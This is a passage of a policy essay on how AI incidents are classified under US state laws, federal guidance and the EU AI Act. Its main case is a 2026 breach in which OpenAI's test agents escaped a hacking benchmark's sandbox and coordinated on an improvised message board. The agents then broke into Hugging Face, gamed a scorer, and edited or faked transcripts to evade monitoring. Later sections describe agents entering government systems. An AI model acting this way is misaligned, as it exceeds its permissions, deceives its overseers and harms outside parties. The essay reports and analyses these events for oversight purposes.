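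The distinction will be harder to apply, because an agent may read hundreds of web pages during a task, and engineers would need to rule out hidden instructions in all of them before they could be sure an action was uninstructed. A backdoor could take months to find. The first classification should therefore be provisional. The distinction also separates failures that Microsoft's taxonomy groups together. Goal hijacking by hostile instructions falls outside the definition, while the case of the agent that dismissed an employee when its user wanted advice would probably fall within it.

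The agencies that wrote the definition don't describe it consistently. In its press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that fall outside the user's intent. The guidance doesn't require real-world impacts and refers to the operator's controls, not the user's intent. If an agent switched off a monitor during a test and did nothing else, a team using the guidance would probably record an incident, but a team using the press release might not. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses a broader category, "SI incident", which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

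### What happened to the engineers' words

People who build and test models use several of the terms in these laws, but the laws use them more narrowly. METR, for example, scores deception in its records of agents' misbehaviour whether or not the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe. If an agent working on an ordinary programming task deletes lines from its log to hide a shortcut, an engineer can call this deception and start looking for the cause. Under the state laws, someone also has to decide whether the agent was trying to subvert its developer's monitoring and whether its behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. One policy officer might dismiss the hidden shortcut as trivial, while another might worry that an agent able to hide it could hide something much worse.

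The term "evaluation", which previously described a source of evidence, now helps define an exemption from reporting. The exemption makes sense because a developer who had to report every test that elicited deception would have a reason to run fewer of them. But it covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so a model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during a mathematics test could still cause a reportable incident. The federal guidance, by contrast, treats evaluation as one of the main settings in which control incidents occur.

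The definition of "loss of control" changed the most. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments to SB 53 required it to result in death or bodily injury, and added the same condition for the theft of model weights. An engineer can see that an agent has ignored a command to stop, but whether this is a critical safety incident now depends largely on whether anyone was killed or injured, so the same defect could be reportable in one case and not in another.

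The figure of 50 people also came out of the legislative process. An earlier analysis by the California State Assembly gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths. Legislators have to choose some number, but a model's fault is the same whether there are 50 victims or 51.

### What a fixed threshold gains and leaves over

Star expected regulators to try to fix the meaning of shared categories, and the cases that did not fit to gather elsewhere. Fixing a meaning makes sense when the law imposes penalties, because a developer should be able to find out beforehand what it has to report. In New York, a large developer that fails to report an incident can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A common threshold also treats competitors equally, so a company with cautious policy staff does not look more dangerous than a rival merely because it reports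 more.

The state laws do, however, leave some room for interpretation. The threshold of more than 50 is exact, but companies will have to decide for themselves what "materially increased" and "loss of control" mean. Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, which should lead each company to write a more exact definition for its own use. From 2028, independent auditors in Illinois will examine whether large developers comply with the framework requirements. The laws therefore impose the category as a standard but allow some of the local variation that a boundary object needs.

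The laws offer fewer ways for local experience to change the shared definition. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of a critical safety incident. Agencies in New York and Illinois will publish annual reports that can recommend changes to the law, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. All three states keep individual incident reports out of public records and plan to publish only anonymised, aggregated information, so an engineer at another company is unlikely to learn enough to write a new test.

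The state definitions exclude stolen weights that have not yet led to injury, losses of control that cause no harm, damage below a billion dollars, and failures of smaller models. Developers may report more than the law requires, and California and Illinois explicitly encourage them to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models. But an incident that nobody has to report is harder to study than one that an editor files under "other", because the authority may have no record of it. A year without reports could mean that little went wrong, or that all the failures fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout by an AI agent has so far clearly met the states' definition.

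The federal "control incident" looks like the kind of new category that Star expected to form around leftover cases. It requires no injury and leaves "significant" undefined, and the agencies advise organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores. They list a common severity score as future work. This only modestly supports Star's account, because government agencies wrote the category, and misbehaviour by AI agents in 2026 might have prompted it even if the states had written broader laws.

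The state laws could also make the voluntary federal definition binding. They allow a developer to follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own reporting rules if the state has designated it as equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this route and then failed to meet the federal standard would violate state law. The October guidance would first have to meet the states' conditions, but a later version might have this effect.

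### How much should companies have to report?

California passed a narrow law, SB 53, after its governor vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A later analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes its approach as very light-touch and based on transparency. According to the law's findings, it should also avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. SB 53 may well produce more information than another broad bill that failed to become law.

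Officials also have limited time to read reports. If ten developers each recorded 20 minor control failures a day and had to report them all, an agency would receive 73,000 reports a year and might easily overlook a report of a serious failure.

Liability is a harder problem for supporters of broad reporting, since a candid report can help a plaintiff or, as Hoefer adds, a prosecutor. A duty to report every near miss, backed by fines, could lead engineers to write less down. It would also encourage people to choose a milder label, as one CVSS user did when a severity score seemed too high.

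Broader reporting can help people learn from failures before they become disasters. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy and says California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's high threshold works against that purpose because much of the evidence would arrive only after somebody had been hurt.

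Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to using training compute to decide which models reporting laws cover. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They argue that the law should consider an AI system's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, and that companies throughout the supply chain should report incidents. This seems right for agents, since a modest model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a powerful one that only answers questions. But Matias and Zhang warn that reporting will be unreliable until there are standards for AI incidents, so adopting a broader duty too early could produce many reports that nobody can compare.

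The case for narrow reporting thresholds is strongest where a mistake leads to a penalty, and for broad ones where the aim is to learn. Governments can handle these two purposes separately. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety information from the formal reporting of a "qualifying" incident. A narrow legal duty could exist alongside a confidential channel for near misses and smaller failures, with some protection for companies that use it honestly. Policy staff would know when the law required them to act, and engineers could share the cases most useful for preventing the next failure. Companies would be tempted to report serious incidents only through the confidential channel, so an independent reviewer would have to check a sample of those reports.

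## How the July 2026 Hugging Face breach was classified

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share models and datasets. By the end of October, OpenAI, two research groups, a California agency and the EU's AI Office had each judged what kind of event it was, and US federal agencies had published a definition that would cover it. The labels led to different investigations and repairs.

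### The breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The agents taking the test were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they reached the public internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, also took part.

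The agents coordinated on a message board they improvised inside OpenAI's network. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Both organizations are AI safety research groups.

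Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. It wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been predicting, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's security team to the agents. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that OpenAI's models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July.

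### An earlier "security incident"

OpenAI's staff had classified some of this behaviour before the agents attacked Hugging Face. Late on 4 July, heavy agent traffic took down the internal service that hosted the message board. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July and found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes the agents had used and reported the flaw to the software's supplier. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

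The response was reasonable for a security incident, since the responders found a vulnerability and closed it. But investigators of a security incident look for flaws and stolen credentials, and have less reason to ask why agents with separate tasks were writing to each other. Rebuilding the service wiped the message board only as a side effect.

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the improvised board, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

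The label alone does not explain this. The responders of 27 June knew about the board and still let the run continue, so their main problem seems to have been that they saw no reason to take it seriously, rather than that they had no word for it. A published taxonomy might not have given them a reason. MAST, for example, counts withholding information from other agents in a team as a failure, but these agents were supposed to be isolated, and their failure was sharing information.

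OpenAI concluded in August that such behaviour does not "always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a misalignment protocol to its incident response plan. The protocol's triggers include unauthorised coordination between agents, and it has rules on who can stop a run. This fits Star's account of leftover cases, though OpenAI began adding the protocol only after its agents had reached another company's servers.

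### From cyber incident to misalignment

OpenAI (2026) used "security incident" in the title of its 21 July announcement and called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" in the text. Most of the actions it listed were a security team's work: tightening infrastructure controls, running a forensic investigation with Hugging Face and fixing the software flaw. Only the last item mentioned the models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developer intends.

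By 29 July OpenAI had named two sets of outside experts. CrowdStrike, a security company, was checking what the models had done inside the networks, while METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. OpenAI was therefore already treating the breach as both a security incident and a problem of model behaviour.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the technical report, describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It identifies four patterns behind them: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, which is evidence for the second pattern.

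A security engineer can close the route these agents took, but the next agent given an impossible task may look for another route. OpenAI is therefore also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It paused some training runs, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models when they use tools during training and evaluation. If a severe alert comes in, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule is probably the most important change for people who classify failures. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty would have been enough reason to pause it if the alert had counted as severe. OpenAI says its current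 monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the breach to improve the monitors.

The change of label may not have caused the change in repairs. By August investigators had read a great deal of the agents' reasoning, and this evidence could have led OpenAI both to call the behaviour misaligned and to retrain its models.

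### What METR and Redwood could investigate

The July announcement said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, with a lot of help from AI agents, and concluded that the models had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the models had worked out how to produce the secret code that proves a task complete. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

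The classification affects which repair a company chooses. A company that thought its models were stealing answers might hide the answers better, but these agents already had them. In its August account, OpenAI accepts that many agents kept going because they were mistaken about the scorer, although it still names looking up solutions online as a primary driver.

Wijk and colleagues place the breach among "misalignment incidents", a label that fits the scope of their work. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on 7 to 13 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They took no payment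 but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it contains little about what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. A regulator would probably ask about that first, although an alignment researcher could manage without it.

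### Below California's threshold

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office's position is correct for three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, because the breach did not kill or injure anyone and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage.

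It is less clear whether the breach fits the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched ways to edit or delete their own transcripts and worked out how to make one command look like another. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained such fakes, all small in scale. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law exempts deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and the evaluation OpenAI was running, ExploitGym, tests hacking.

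OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which is neither a control nor a monitor. It could also argue that a few faked commands do not demonstrate the materially increased risk of catastrophe that the law requires. Both arguments are good, and California may well have reached the right answer. But Snow gave that answer sixteen days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of faked transcripts.

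The reporting deadline makes this kind of question harder. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it would have had until 4 August to report it. The outside investigators first arrived on 29 July and finished their last visit on 16 August, after that date. Their software had trouble distinguishing messages about tricking the scorer from messages about tampering with logs, so they combined the two in one category. The distinction matters little to a researcher studying how agents cheat, but under SB 53 it could determine whether an event involves the subversion of monitoring.

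The breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so California received no report under that law. OpenAI and the investigators it gave access to made the details public. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has separately announced an investigation into the breach.

### The notice to Brussels

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think this is unclear, because the breach caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and the Commission's broader guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta link to that article in support of their doubts, so the disagreement may be smaller than it seems. Both pieces treat the duty to report as uncertain protection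 against the next breach.

OpenAI labelled the Hugging Face breach both a "security incident" and "misalignment", and in Europe the choice of label affects the reporting deadline. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that a model's unintended behaviour has no obvious deadline if nobody can show a concrete consequence.

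The Next Web also questions whether the Act covers the breach, because its duties apply once a company has placed a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible was never released. This argument is weakened by the fact that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. But if the research model had acted alone, a company might have argued that the Act did not apply.

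The AI Office judged OpenAI's notice insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. By then the Office had gained new powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* states that enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August, which was after the breach. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and companies can also be fined for giving incomplete information.

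Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. An engineer would want to know which control failed first, but the Commission asks policy questions because it needs to decide whether it has authority over an event and whether the company is managing the risk.

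OpenAI has not treated all such events alike. It filed an EU report on an event it called misalignment, in which agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass messages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had not filed a formal report on another episode, "RubyGems", though it was in contact with the AI Office about it. If one company can't apply the category consistently, its competitors will probably differ even more.

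### How the federal definition would sort it

The federal guidance did not appear until October, but the July breach would have been fairly easy to classify under it. The breach was a control incident at OpenAI because the agents took significant actions that OpenAI, their operator, had not instructed, and these actions compromised its controls. It was also a cybersecurity incident at both companies, because OpenAI had told the agents to hack only the software in the test, and they compromised systems they had no permission to enter.

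One agent's behavior is hard to classify. OpenAI says the agent stopped because attacking real infrastructure was outside its task, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It was following an instruction, but not one from its operator or an outside adversary. The guidance avoids most of this problem by allowing a control incident to involve several agents, so investigators can treat the group as a single source instead of classifying 700 agents one by one.

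The definition would also have covered events before July. Agents got onto the internet in late May and took over an internal service in June. Neither event is known to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI, but both would probably count as control incidents. A failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May would probably count as a near miss. A company that listed such events would have had several entries by the time it opened the "security incident" of 5 July, though someone would still have had to read them together.

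Criminal law is a poor fit for the breach. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, and here no person intended the access. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage", and indictments or sanctions might follow.

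The table sets out what followed from the main classifications.

| Who classified it | As what | Who was told or investigated | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's responders, 5 July | A security incident | The security team; the software's supplier | New credentials and a rebuilt service; tests resumed in two days |
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An attack by AI agents | Its own security team; the public | It removed the intruder and replaced credentials |
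| OpenAI, 21 July | A cyber incident | Hugging Face, the public and CrowdStrike | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, cut network access and withdrew the research model |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Misaligned behaviour as well as a security failure | METR and Redwood Research, who had begun in July | Changes to training, monitoring and the rules for stopping a run |
| California's emergency office, 10 August | Below the reporting threshold | No report required under SB 53 | Calls to strengthen the law |
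| EU AI Office, by October | An incident with an insufficient notice | The Office itself | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Medicare, visas and a police tip

Other incidents in 2026 suggest that who heard about a failure depended on more than its label. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

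OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection on the day it discovered it. The Australian case went differently, but classification probably doesn't explain why, since both were breaches by OpenAI's agents and "security incident" would have fitted either. A likelier explanation is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its engineers were in contact with OpenAI's. In the Australian case, OpenAI had to start the conversation itself, and staff who agree on a category may still not know whom to call.

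A security label can miss failures like those Anthropic disclosed in October. Hoefer reports that the State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications filed by an Anthropic model and said its systems were never compromised. For the department, this was not a security breach, but the model had still left its practice environment at Anthropic. The Philadelphia police complained about how long Anthropic took to detect and report a false tip from another of its models. A monitor that looks only for stolen credentials or unusual network traffic would probably miss both events, since anyone can fill in a public form.

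Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government. The White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing the process. The task force's remit includes hacks and jailbreaks, in which a person makes a model misbehave. The federal definition of a control incident excludes these events. American companies may soon have to classify the same event under two federal schemes, as well as those of the states and the EU.

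### Proposals to widen the categories

In September, GovAI, an AI governance think tank, called for broader reporting laws, using the Hugging Face breach as its main example. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, most of which match something that went wrong or nearly did.

Two recommendations concern which incidents laws should cover. One is to include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove the argument that an unreleased model is exempt. The other is to include near misses, which might have produced a report about the agents' early attempts to get online. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs that began in July, so any such law would need to let companies group similar events.

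Three other GovAI recommendations concern evidence: independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, and rules on which data developers must keep. Better attribution might have saved time in July, when OpenAI, whose agents had breached Hugging Face, contacted the company as a worried customer. A required investigation could also have examined OpenAI's response, which Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine.

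GovAI also recommends trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and requiring developers to plan repairs, carry them out and share what they learned. The protection is probably necessary, because an opposing lawyer would look for details like those in OpenAI's technical report, which gives the dates on which staff noticed warning signs and did not act on them.

Since the attack, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed the vetoed SB 1047, have publicly called for strengthening SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to change it.

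### The shared record and the four tests

The most successful cooperation in this case relied on matching evidence rather than on a category. On 20 July Hugging Face was dealing with an outside attacker, while OpenAI was dealing with models that had misbehaved in a test. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating one event, although neither had adopted the other's description of it.

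The record of the breach (logs, credentials, messages and transcripts) therefore meets the four tests for a boundary object quite well among engineers. Security teams used it to find and remove the intruders, and alignment researchers used it to learn why agents had joined in. They all shared a simple account of which agents entered which systems and when, and each team added detail for its own purposes. Information also moved in both directions. Wijk and colleagues told OpenAI that their data was incomplete, OpenAI gave them more, and their findings informed its report. Nobody had to decide first whether the breach was a security or a misalignment failure.

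Hugging Face, too, could make its requests without settling what to call the event. On 25 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence and to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The record worked much less well between engineers and policy staff. OpenAI held most of it and decided what outsiders could see or quote, which supports Huvila's argument that shared documents can also be a source of authority. Four months after the breach, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been and where they had occurred.

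The categories determined what people had to do more than they helped people understand the breach. Classifying it as a "security incident" activated a response team in July, while California received no report because the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold. On the four tests, the legal categories look like imposed standards. Companies and officials used them, but nothing learned from the breach has yet changed the wording of SB 53. "Misalignment" comes closer to a boundary object. Alignment researchers at OpenAI and METR use the term, and OpenAI is turning it into exact triggers for its responders. It is unclear whether OpenAI's policy staff use it in their own work, because the published accounts hardly mention those staff.

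The record could not fully replace a category. Responders had evidence of the message board on 27 June, but it made no difference because they had no rule for stopping when agents wrote to each other.

One case cannot show that such a rule would have prevented the breach. The on-call staff might have classified the board as harmless, and the agents might have found another way out. The case is also atypical because it is unusually well documented. The victim went public first and OpenAI then let outsiders in, whereas the public knows little about how companies classified the breaches they kept quiet. OpenAI also wrote much of the evidence after the breach, when it had legal and reputational concerns. A better test would be to track OpenAI's new protocol for a year and count how often an alert about agents communicating led someone to stop a run, and how often that person then told the policy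 team.
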